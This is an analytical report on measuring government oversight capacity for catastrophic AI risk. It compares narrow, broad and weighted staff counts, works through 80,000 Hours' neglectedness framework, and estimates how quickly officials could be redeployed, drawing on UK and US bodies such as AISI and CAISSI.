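# Counting AI Oversight Capacity Across Standards Bodies, Regulators and Security Agencies

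## What is being counted, and why totals differ

A handful of government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI Safety unit of the European Union's AI Office, exist mainly to test or supervise the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many more officials deal with AI from inside agencies whose main task is something else. These dispersed staff work in data-protection authorities, consumer regulators, standards bodies, cybersecurity agencies and defence ministries. The total number of people in government working on the gravest dangers of AI can change several times over depending on how many of the dispersed staff are counted.

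### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, but definitions vary in scope. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes leading models in specialised fields, as well as the agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and robots that companies build on frontier models. It sets no threshold of size or computing power and notes that the boundary moves. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires a state department to reconsider the definition every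 year from 2027. An official who inspects AI-driven robots might therefore be counted under the wider definition but not under California's.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from an AI-aided biological attack, a disabling cyberattack or loss of human control over an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the ordinary technical definition of risk, used here, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Californian statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack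 or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The 50-person threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The list of conduct narrows the definition more than the threshold does, since it excludes cases such as a hiring program that discriminates against thousands of applicants.

European officials use the term "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act ties to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to their significant impact. This is looser than the Californian wording, so anyone who treats the two terms as synonyms will count some European work that has little to do with catastrophe.

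Oversight capacity is the staff time, skill, access and authority that a government can apply to examining AI developers and acting on what it finds. A body can have some of these without the others. AISI has skilled testers, but as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, it is not a regulator, and it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to see models before release. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies on similar components: the powers of the oversight body, its funding and expertise, and its procedures for working with other agencies. The top grade for resources requires ring-fenced, long-term money and plans to recruit, train and keep specialists. A staff count measures staff time and gives some indication of skill, but it doesn't measure access or authority.

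Headcount is the number of people a body employs on a task, regardless of how much of their time they spend on it. If three lawyers in a privacy office each spend one day a week on AI, the office has an AI headcount of three. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so the same three lawyers count as 0.6 FTE.

### Why the work sits in so many places

AI is used in every sector, and most sectors already had a regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have remits relating to AI, none of them dedicated to it. Three of these appeared in February 2026 before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers: the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their witnesses defended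 the arrangement, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the people best placed to regulate it in a given field are those who already know the field.

Totals also differ because some officials oversee AI under existing law. The same witnesses told the committee that the Equality Act already gave them most of the legal framework they needed to deal with discrimination by AI systems, but that they lacked money and staff. Such law has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) summarises the committee's finding that UK law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, and that regulators can neither test a system before release nor block the release of a dangerous one. An official may therefore work full time on AI under such a law without ever examining a frontier model.

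AI roles in the US government are just as scattered. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a guide with officeholders and budget requests from 2024, lists AI roles in the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and State, and in independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The roles have little in common. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency protects physical and computer infrastructure, and the National Science Foundation funds research.

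Dedicated AI bodies came late. The UK founded AISI in 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute drew its authority from an executive order that President Biden issued in October of that year. The US institute has since changed its name twice, so a careless search can count one small office three times. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which houses the office, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

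The new bodies also did not bring all the frontier work into one place. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and testing. Some of the people who know most about weapons or intrusions therefore work for other agencies.

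### An early statement of the problem

The question of what to count is older than the bodies dedicated to AI. In the mid-2010s, people often said AI policy could wait. In 2015 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, told the BBC it was much too early to think about regulation. Brundage and Bryson replied in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that governments were already making AI policy without calling it that. They described a patchwork of policies and sorted it into three kinds.

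Direct AI policy specifically targets AI-based technologies, such as through rules for driverless cars or public funding of AI research. Indirect AI policy targets something else but also affects AI. For example, patent law affects which companies can use an algorithm, and science teaching affects how many people can write one. AI-relevant policy neither targets AI nor affects its development much, but the people making it would benefit from knowing where AI was heading. Brundage and Bryson's examples were education, urban planning and welfare, where decisions made now will still be in force when the technology is very different.

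They argued that government expertise was scattered over many agencies and that its overall level was low "even when adding up all those people". As evidence, they cited the Department of Transportation, which had needed NASA's help to investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves. They did not want all the experts in one place, since many agencies face AI questions and need someone who understands them. Building on a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, they suggested a Federal AI and Robotics Commission to coordinate the work, and special hiring laws so that government could compete with industry salaries.

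Every count discussed here traces back to the claim about adding up, which was made without a tally. One anecdote about cars can show that a department lacked a skill, but not how much skill the whole government had. The three kinds of policy also need care when used to count staff, because they sort policies by target and not by the size of the danger. A driverless-car rule is direct AI policy in Brundage and Bryson's sense, but it is not direct work on catastrophic risk, which in this report means testing, supervising or restricting frontier models because of that risk.

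Ten years on, governments have offices that test frontier models, and at least one US state has written catastrophic risk into law. The hiring problem looks much the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most governments still struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise at scale. A coordinating body is also still under debate, at least in Britain, where the regulators who testified in February 2026 wanted one and the Joint Committee went further in September, asking for a new independent body to oversee AI. Oversight capacity is still scattered, as Brundage and Bryson described, but whether the total is still low depends on what is counted.

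### Who needs the number

People deciding where to put money or careers often ask how neglected a problem is, meaning how much effort already goes into it relative to its size. One more official working on catastrophic risk from AI may make a noticeable difference if only a few hundred in the world do so now, but if tens of thousands do, the case for adding another is weaker and the case for redirecting some of them is stronger. Counting too many or too few can therefore misdirect money and careers, and both errors are easy to make because "oversight" covers both a team testing a model for bioweapons knowledge and a team checking the terms of a chatbot subscription.

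Legislators need a count when they set budgets. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes one such attempt in July 2026. CAISI had received $10 million in each of three fiscal years. A bill to give it a permanent legal basis provided $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. That depends partly on what other agencies already do, because a centre that can borrow weapons scientists from the Department of Energy needs fewer of its own. Parliaments also face this question when they fund ordinary regulators, which may have to do AI work within existing budgets. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which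 its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut, and any AI work it takes on comes out of that.

There is also disagreement over who should audit AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for leaving most audits to private firms, partly on the grounds that governments lack the specialists. A reliable count of government specialists would test that premise.

Analysts, politicians and journalists also compare AI with older hazards such as aviation and nuclear power. Baroness Chakrabarti told the February hearing that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasted the "tiny" CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. Such comparisons can easily mislead, because an aviation authority's headcount covers the whole institution, including inspectors, lawyers and payroll clerks,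 while a count of a few dozen model testers covers only one laboratory.

Even the budgets of two dedicated bodies can be hard to compare. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times that of CAISI, its American counterpart. A few months later, the Associated Press put it at about eight times. If CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, AISI's would be somewhat under $60 million by the first ratio and about $80 million by the second. The budget year, the exchange rate or the treatment of computing costs might explain the gap, but neither article gives enough detail to tell. If journalists' figures for a single well-known institute can differ by a third, totals for whole governments will differ by much more.

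### Three counts from one staff list

A narrow count includes only direct work. A broad count includes everyone in government whose job concerns overseeing AI. A weighted count includes each team only for the share of its time that bears on catastrophic risk. Supporters of each count disagree about what makes work relevant.

Even within one organisation, such as the EU AI Office, the total depends on which staff are counted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Office's staff work across six units, including one for excellence in AI and robotics and one for "AI for Societal Good". The AI Safety unit and the AI Regulation and Compliance unit are responsible for enforcing the rules on AI agents, but exactly how they divide the work remains unclear. Using the Office's full headcount to measure Europe's capacity to supervise frontier models would include people whose job is to promote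 useful AI.

An invented agency makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a Technology Safety Agency has 60 full-time employees whose job descriptions mention AI.

| Team | People | Share of time on catastrophic risk | Narrow count | Broad count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Checks how power and phone companies use AI, and helps them prepare for AI-aided attacks | 12 | 25% | 0 | 12 | 3 |
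| Approves AI software for laboratories, and advises the model testers on pathogens and toxins | 8 | 25% | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Pursues misleading chatbots and discriminatory lending software | 24 | 0% | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Builds the agency's own AI tools | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **6** | **50** | **11** |

The three totals are each counted correctly but include different work. The narrow total of 6 leaves out supporting work equal to five people's time. That work addresses part of the risk without supervising any model, by hardening likely targets and giving the testers knowledge of weapons. The broad total of 50 includes it, along with 24 people who protect consumers and do no day-to-day work on catastrophic risk. Those 24 may still matter in an emergency. If the consumer team can order a product off the market, the agency has some reserve capacity that a count weighted by present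 working time leaves out. All three totals exclude the ten toolmakers because they use AI but don't oversee anyone else's.

The weighted total of 11 depends on the two figures of 25%, and in real agencies outsiders usually have to estimate such shares. The total would be 8 if the network and laboratory teams spent a tenth of their time on catastrophic risk, and 16 if they spent half. The narrow and broad totals don't change with these shares, but they do depend on how the agency labels its teams. If the agency put its model testers and network staff into one "AI security" division, an analyst working from the organisation chart could easily report a narrow count of 18.

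## Deciding whose work should count

The invented agency's totals of 6, 50 and 11 came from three different rules about which teams to count. Some people would include dispersed staff, arguing that they have legal powers, know particular sectors and might be moved in an emergency. Others would exclude them, arguing that most lack a mandate for frontier risk, access to unreleased models and time to work on either.

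### The case for counting dispersed staff

A dedicated body can find that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop its release. Britain's AISI is in that position, as was the US AI Safety Institute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the US institute as working mostly by partnering with companies on evaluations. According to Caputo, the stronger American powers lie in the export controls on advanced chips, which a different part of the Commerce Department administers. A count that left out those officials would miss some of the people with the most legal power over who can train a large model.

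A legal power helps only if officials can use it in time to prevent harm. A British regulator may be able to impose heavy fines, but usually only after a model has been released. A power may also have no effect at first, because a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* assesses legal force separately from resources partly for this reason. Legal power is therefore a good reason to count officials who can restrain developers or restrict things developers need, such as chips, but a weak reason to count officials who can act only after an injured customer complains.

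Knowing a sector is a different skill from testing models. An AI-aided attack would hit a specific target, perhaps a water company or a hospital network, and sector regulators know which pumps and records matter most. Model testers can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but they usually can't estimate how long an attack would leave a city without water.

Caputo, by contrast, describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sector rules for areas such as housing and consumer protection. The frontier layer deals with harms that only frontier models can cause, which leaves sector regulators free to focus on what they do best. If that division of labour is right, a housing regulator's AI staff have a different job, and adding them to a frontier total is a mistake. Sector knowledge seems a good reason to count people who protect essential services or control dangerous pathogens,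 but a poor one where the risk is loss of control over an AI system, because that risk belongs to no sector.

Caputo also gives a less familiar reason to look beyond the dedicated bodies. Regulators could watch the frontier with few people because few companies could afford pretraining, the enormous first stage of training that produced the best models. If other methods start to yield the same capabilities, Caputo expects many more companies to reach the frontier, and a small office that follows a few known developers will no longer be enough. The frontier has widened somewhat since Caputo wrote. *An Evaluation Framework* reports that several Chinese companies are building leading systems, which independent assessments put about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models by mid-2026. With more developers, problems can start in more places. Officials outside the dedicated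 bodies might notice them first, but only if someone has taught them what to look for.

Finally, governments can reassign staff. A government with 30 model testers and 1,000 other AI officials could, on paper, more than quadruple its testing staff by moving a tenth of the others into testing. How useful they would be depends on clearances, training, access and law, and some of these take months to arrange.

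### The case against

An equality commission exists to prevent discrimination, so its staff would exceed their remit if they spent public money on stopping AI models from helping people make nerve agents. The same is true of most consumer and privacy teams.

But some old mandates cover a catastrophe whatever its cause. An authority that must keep a nuclear plant safe has to care about an intruder in the plant's network, whether it is a person or an AI agent. The objection about mandates excludes many teams from the count, but not those responsible for dangerous materials and essential services.

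A stronger objection concerns access, since nobody can test a model they can't run. Developers give a few government testers access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements, while a telecoms regulator normally sees only what any paying customer sees. This objection is close to decisive against counting the regulator's work as direct, but much weaker against counting supporting work. A team that persuades hospitals to keep offline copies of their records reduces the damage from an AI-aided cyberattack without seeing the model involved.

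Staff time is scarce at agencies such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Small shares of many people's time add up for simple tasks, such as passing on reports of strange incidents, but hardly at all for expert ones. A defender of the broad count can correctly say that 2,000 inspectors who each give 1% of their time make 20 FTE, but each inspector has only about two days a year. That is enough to read a bulletin and attend a briefing, but not to learn to evaluate a frontier model.

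### How effective altruists treat indirect effort

Much of this dispute is about how much people help with a problem while pursuing other goals. Effective altruists, who try to find where money and work do the most good, have argued about this for years under the heading of neglectedness.

The standard treatment is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice, and it wants to know how much good one more person would do on a given problem. It multiplies three quantities:

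- **Scale:** the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- **Solvability:** the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** how much one more person adds, in proportion, to the effort already under way.

One more person raises the effort on a problem by 0.25% if 400 people already work on it, but by only 0.025% if 4,000 do. The framework converts this into points, with 8 for about 100 full-time staff, 6 for 1,000 and 4 for 10,000. Two points represent a factor of ten, so counting ten times as many people makes a problem look one-tenth as neglected.

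The framework calls work by groups consciously focused on a problem "direct effort", and work by groups that focus on something adjacent or act for other reasons "indirect effort". Direct effort is broader than direct work as defined earlier, since a team that hardens hospitals because of AI is making a direct effort but doing supporting work. In an example from 80,000 Hours, little money goes to research on preventing the causes of ageing, but far more goes to general biomedical research, which probably produces most of the progress on ageing.

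The framework usually leaves the biomedical researchers out of the total. It counts only direct effort because indirect effort is hard to measure and harder to adjust for usefulness. It then corrects for this omission when scoring solvability. If other people have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of what remains. According to the framework, an analyst can also use a weighted measure of all effort, which should give roughly the same answer if it is used for both factors.

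A small example shows why. Suppose a problem has 400 people working on it directly and indirect effort worth another 400.

- **Direct effort only:** one more person raises effort by 1/400. But direct effort is only half of all effort, so each percentage rise in it achieves half as much. The result is in proportion to 1/400 × 1/2, or 1/800.
- **All effort, weighted:** one more person raises effort by 1/800, and there is nothing left to correct. The result is again in proportion to 1/800.

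An analyst who counts only the 400 government staff, without marking down solvability to account for everyone else, makes an extra person look twice as useful as they are. If the analyst counts all 800 and still marks down solvability, the extra person looks half as useful as they are. A narrow count of government staff is therefore a legitimate input to a neglectedness estimate provided that someone corrects solvability later, though people who quote the narrow figure by itself rarely do.

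*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* applied the direct-only rule to AI. In December 2022 it raised the organisation's estimate from 300 to 400 FTE worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It left out people still training for the work, engineers whose systems might help safety research, and all indirect work. Of the three methods it combined, two gave averages of about 350 and the third, which allowed for relevant work in universities, gave about 680, so the choice of method nearly doubled the total even under a single definition. The estimate took about two days, and its author thought spending longer would be a waste of time because the field was highly neglected at either figure.

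One reader objected that the count left out many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from the work it included, and that telling sympathetic people they don't count was bad politics. Only the first objection bears on the size of the number, because it means the rule included or excluded people partly by motive.

Labels caused a similar problem later. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people, but only in organisations that describe their own work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours put the number working on major AI risks at "a few thousand" and compared it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity. This compares people working on a risk with the whole staff of an institution. It can't establish the size of the gap between AI and environmental work, though the gap may well be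 as large as 80,000 Hours believes.

The fullest argument for counting indirect effort is *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020. It starts with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and asks what fraction of their work helps with controlling very advanced systems. The fraction has two parts. Some work on making AI more capable also makes today's systems safer, and some of that carries over to future systems. Some work on today's safety carries over as well. In symbols, the relevant fraction is

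(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of research on capabilities, S the share on short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. The essay then cuts the value of the result by 80%, because people who aim at something else presumably help less.

If C is 80%, S is 5% and both overlaps are 10%, all invented inputs, the relevant fraction is 1.3%. For 90,000 academics, that gives 1,170 people, or 234 after the discount, which is not far from the number of people then working on the problem deliberately. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the 234 falls to 23. The result therefore depends on SL, an overlap that nobody has measured, even when the field is large.

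Commenters mostly criticized the discount. One thought it should be much steeper than 80%, because the core problems need focused attention and people trying to do something else will rarely solve them. Another pointed out that nobody calls animal welfare crowded just because universities are full of people who study animals. The essay concluded that its larger total probably shouldn't change the priority of AI safety, since the field was still tiny relative to its importance.

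The commenters seem right about expert work on frontier models, because a fraud investigator's ordinary work doesn't also make progress on loss of control. The commenters seem less right about securing targets, because defending a power company against ordinary criminals also helps defend it against criminals with AI. Even there, nearly every problem gets some indirect help, so this help makes AI look less neglected than other problems only if AI gets more of it than they do.

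### Matching the rule to the question

The word "neglected" has several meanings. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists three from 80,000 Hours' own writing: that more resources would allow promising work to go ahead, that you care about the cause much more than the rest of society does, and that few people or dollars currently go to it. Counting staff measures only the last, so even a perfect count will mislead someone who wants to know one of the others.

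A neglectedness estimate should count present effort on the risk, including supporting work and unintended help from other teams, each discounted for relevance. It should exclude reserve capacity, since those people are busy with something else. However, 80,000 Hours suggests also considering where resources are heading. If a problem has 50 officials and money approved for 500, counting only the 50 would overstate how neglected it is.

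An adequacy test measures whether a government could cope with a particular event. If a developer reported that a copy of its most dangerous model had been stolen, for example, ministers would want testers who know the model, network defenders, police, and lawyers who can order a data centre to shut down. Few of those people work mainly on frontier AI, but leaving them out would understate what the government could do. This count should therefore include them as reserve capacity and note how soon each group could start.

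A hiring decision depends on the effect of one more person in a particular job, not on either total. *against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that a crowding score is much weaker evidence than even a brief look at the cause itself, and that the framework fails where progress does little good until all the parts are in place. This can be true of government oversight. If testers' reports go to an office with no power to act on them, a tenth tester adds little, but a first lawyer may add a great deal. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes a related point. A government with 1,000 AI officials may employ only one who understands how a model could help someone enhance a virus, and a second such person would be worth more than another generalist.

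### Five questions for any team

The same five questions can be put to any team, whatever its agency calls it.

1. **Does its mandate cover the risk?** Look in the statute or the written terms of reference for biological attack, major cyberattack, loss of control, or a duty broad enough to include them. "Responsible AI" in a job title is not enough.
2. **Can it see the models?** Running an unreleased model is the best access. Reading the developer's internal safety documents is weaker but useful. Using the public product is what everyone has.
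3. **Can it act?** The team may have its own power to restrict a model, or a regular route to someone who does. A team that can only publish advice has influence, which is harder to rely on.
4. **Has it the skill?** A tester needs to know machine learning and the hazard in question. An infrastructure inspector needs to know the infrastructure.
5. **How much of its time goes to this?** Of the five answers, this one is the most likely to be wrong.

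The answers give a grade.

| Grade | Mandate | Sees the models | Can act | Skill | Time on it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | Covers the risk | Yes, or sees the developer's documents | On models or developers, alone or through a partner | In frontier AI or its hazards | Regular |
| Supporting work | Covers part of the risk | Not needed | On likely targets, or by helping testers | In its own field | Some |
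| Reserve capacity | Covers something else | Not now | Has a power or skill that could transfer | Partial | None |
| Other AI work | Covers something else | Makes no difference | Nothing that would transfer | Makes no difference | None |

Each task gets its own grade, so one person can have two grades. A mandate without staff time gets a reserve grade at most, however strong the statute. The table doesn't settle every case, so borderline ones need some judgement.

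**Direct or supporting work.** A weapons scientist at a national laboratory helps a model-testing institute. If she writes questions about toxins for the institute, she is supplying expertise, which is supporting work. If she joins the testers for six weeks, runs the model and judges whether its answers would help an attacker, only those six weeks of her year are direct work.

**Supporting work or reserve capacity.** An electricity regulator employs inspectors who check power companies' defences against intrusion. Their ordinary inspections would reduce the harm from an AI-aided attack, but counting all work that does so would bring in nearly the whole cybersecurity workforce. A workable rule is to grade as supporting only the time they spend preparing for what AI changes, such as faster and more numerous attacks, and to grade the rest of their inspection time as reserve capacity. A neglectedness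 estimate still has to account for the ordinary inspections as indirect effort, either by counting them at a discount or by including their effect in its solvability figure.

A team's power counts as reserve capacity, rather than other AI work, if the team could lawfully use it in the emergency the analyst has in mind. For example, a privacy team can order a company to stop processing personal data, which might halt a chatbot. If the dangerous model also breaks privacy law, that power is reserve capacity. If the only complaint is that the model explains how to culture anthrax, the team has no grounds to act, and its work belongs with other AI work until a legislature changes the law.

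### Promoters, toolmakers and conflicting aims

Officials who encourage businesses to adopt AI, or who fund AI research for economic growth, do other AI work, even when their unit is part of an organisation with a safety function, as some units of the EU AI Office are. They may understand the technology very well, and a few could make good testers in a crisis. Those few can be listed by name in the reserve, but a whole promotion unit shouldn't be included.

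Staff who govern their own agency's use of AI are harder to classify. Most check that a benefits system makes fair decisions or that employees don't paste secrets into a chatbot, which counts as other AI work. But an official who decides whether a frontier model may control weapons or a power network is handling part of a catastrophic risk, so the time spent on that decision counts as supporting work. Procurement officers may also have some leverage over developers. *An Evaluation Framework* notes that purchasing rules can make testing and risk management a condition of selling to the state. An officer who has the authority to impose such conditions on a frontier developer, but no current instruction to do so, counts as reserve capacity.

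Some agencies also have aims that conflict with caution. The US government has asked many of its agencies to move quickly. According to *An Evaluation Framework*, a 2025 executive order required a plan centred on American leadership and the removal of barriers to AI development, and the resulting plan contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. An official who works on chips or data centres under such a plan may restrict a rival's access to computing power while also helping a domestic company get more of it.

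If Tuesday's work raises the risk, perhaps the official should count as zero, or as a negative number. The argument for a negative number is that adding together people who undo one another's work makes the effort look larger than it is. Counts of people working on climate change, for example, include campaigners both for and against nuclear power. Similarly, a government with 50 people supervising frontier developers and 500 helping those developers go faster may be adding risk overall.

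People often disagree about whether a kind of work should add to the total or be subtracted from it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a concern that even some technical safety research could increase the danger, because methods that make a model follow instructions better also make it a better product, and so speed up development. It adds that this concern applies to some kinds of safety work much more than to others. Anyone who subtracts promotion staff because they speed up AI therefore has to consider subtracting some safety staff too, and the total will then mostly reflect the analyst's views about acceleration. Subtraction also hides differences in capacity. A government with fifty supervisors and fifty promoters would score zero, the same as a government with neither, even though only the first has staff who could test a model now.

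A measure of oversight capacity should therefore count promotion work as zero and report it on a separate line. *An Evaluation Framework* similarly treats public benefit and innovation as a separate part of its assessment of policies. Negative values make sense in a study of a government's net effect on risk, which is a different and much harder project.

Conflicting aims still matter for the third question, whether a team can act. If the minister who receives the testers' warnings is also responsible for attracting AI investment, the testers' time counts in full but their power to act is doubtful. A past case in which the minister accepted an unwelcome warning would be better evidence of that power than an organisation chart.

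### How fast could officials be redeployed?

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a good historical example of rapid redeployment. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. They recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died.

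The FDA's staff could move at once because they already worked for the right agency and knew how to trace a medicine, but they arrived after the deaths had begun. An American Medical Association laboratory was the first to test the product for toxicity, and the FDA could not demand safety evidence before sale until Congress gave it that power in 1938. The episode supports the claim that officials can respond quickly to a familiar kind of emergency, but it gives little support to the idea that a privacy lawyer could do the same with a frontier model, or that redeployment can replace checks before release.

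A reassigned official might need a security clearance, training, access to the model and a change in the law. Clearance times are the best documented, at least in the United States. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports government figures from 2026 showing that a Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision on its findings. *DCSA Processing Times* (Jones) cites a government-wide figure of 205 days for the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. For the lower Secret clearance, one official report gave 104 days for that quarter, and the next report changed the figure to 92 without mentioning the revision.

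These numbers are unreliable. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a December 2025 audit that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. The investigation stage has become faster. The time for the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations fell by 50 days, or 32%, in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's official progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. Seven or eight months is a fair estimate for the whole vetting process.

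Some officials could avoid the wait for a clearance, because CAISSI (formerly CAISI) leads unclassified evaluations and many defence and intelligence staff already have clearances. It is uncertain whether a new agency would accept an existing clearance promptly. In January 2024, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no reliable data on how far agencies accept one another's clearances.

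No comparable record exists for training time, so any figure is a guess. An experienced security tester might be useful on a frontier model within weeks. A lawyer or safety inspector would probably need six months to a year before doing technical work unsupervised, although a lawyer could draft orders from the first day. Access depends mainly on which body the official joins. If the body already has agreements with developers, access might take days. A new body would have to negotiate, and under a voluntary system a company can refuse.

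Legal change is slow and hard to predict. The 1938 law passed within about a year of a scandal, when Congress already favoured acting. It gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended that to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness only in 1962, after another disaster. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied a year later. In Britain, Caputo recorded a government promise to pass a frontier AI bill in 2025, but the legal gap that the Joint Committee on Human Rights described was still open in September 2026.

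| Need | With preparation | From a standing start |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Days or weeks, if the new agency accepts an existing one | Seven or eight months for US Top Secret |
| Training | Weeks for an experienced security tester | Six months to a year for most others |
| Access to models | Days, through a body with existing agreements | Unknown, and a company may refuse |
| Legal power | None needed, if present law covers the case | About a year at best, and often much longer |

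The training times and everything in the middle column are rough judgements. Clearance and training can happen at the same time, so an uncleared American official might start classified testing after about eight months if the law needed no change. That could be soon enough to help with a danger that builds up over a year or two, but not with a stolen model or a fast-moving cyberattack, which would need people who could start within days.

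An adequacy test should therefore split the reserve by readiness, perhaps into officials available within a week, within three months and later. Governments can move people into the first group by completing their security clearances and secondment papers in advance and training them alongside the model testers for a few weeks each year. Without evidence of such preparation, analysts should be sceptical of a large reserve, even if many officials have "AI" in their job titles.

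## Measuring staff and working time

Governments publish headcounts more readily than data on how staff spend their time. An analyst who has graded a team as direct work, supporting work, reserve capacity or other AI work still needs to know how many people are in it and how much of their time the grade covers. The evidence usually comes from records kept for other purposes.

### From a list of units to a range

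1. List the units that might count before looking for any numbers. Starting points differ widely. Computer Weekly reported at least 13 UK regulators with AI remits, while the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) refers to about 90 UK regulators of all kinds. The list also needs bodies that aren't regulators, such as the 23 officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) who were assessing AI risks and coordinating the regulators at the time of the Lords inquiry.
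2. Find the staff of each unit, and write down exactly what the source counted: people, posts, specialists or hours. If there is no figure, write "unknown" and not zero.
3. Convert to FTE by multiplying the number of people by the share of their time and by the part of the year they worked. Six people at half time for four months make 6 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 FTE.
4. Remove overlaps, so that each hour of work appears once.
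5. Date the figure by the day or period it describes, which may be a year or more before publication.
6. State a range, by doing the sum once with the lowest plausible inputs and once with the highest.

Suppose ten people in each of four teams do some AI work, and the analyst guesses that they spend between 5% and 50% of their time on it. Each team then contributes between 0.5 and 5 FTE, and the four together contribute between 2 and 20. If the analyst judged each team on separate evidence, some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the true total is probably well inside that range. But if the analyst based all four guesses on one hunch about what working "partly" on AI means, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and the analyst should keep the full range.

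### What each kind of source measures

For working time, the sources rank roughly as follows, with the best first.

| Source | What it measures | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time records | Hours that staff logged on a named task | Work that staff logged under another name |
| Parliamentary answers and letters to committees | Whatever the question asked about | Anything the question left out |
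| Budget documents | Money, and sometimes approved posts | Vacancies, and spending on things other than pay |
| Organisation charts | Units and reporting lines | Time, and help from other units |
| Job advertisements | Posts an agency wants to fill | Whether anyone took the job |
| Professional profiles | The job titles people give themselves | People who have left, and people who keep their work private |
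| Press reports | A figure from one of the sources above | The definition behind the figure |

This ranking of sources would change for another purpose. An organisation chart shows which units exist better than a time sheet does, and a job advertisement may describe a team's tasks in more detail than a budget does. A low-ranking source can also quote a high-ranking one. The most precise British figure, for example, comes from a parliamentary answer that quoted time records.

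### What British departments answered in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI mainly to existing regulators. In May, DSIT received a parliamentary question about how much of each regulator's budget went on regulating AI, and how many staff worked on this wholly and how many partly. Scully (2023) replied for the department in *Artificial Intelligence* that identifying distinct "AI resource" was not straightforward, and gave no numbers.

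In June, MPs tried asking departments individually. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023) lists the Labour MP Lucy Powell as the author of the question to the energy department. At least six other departments received nearly identical questions.

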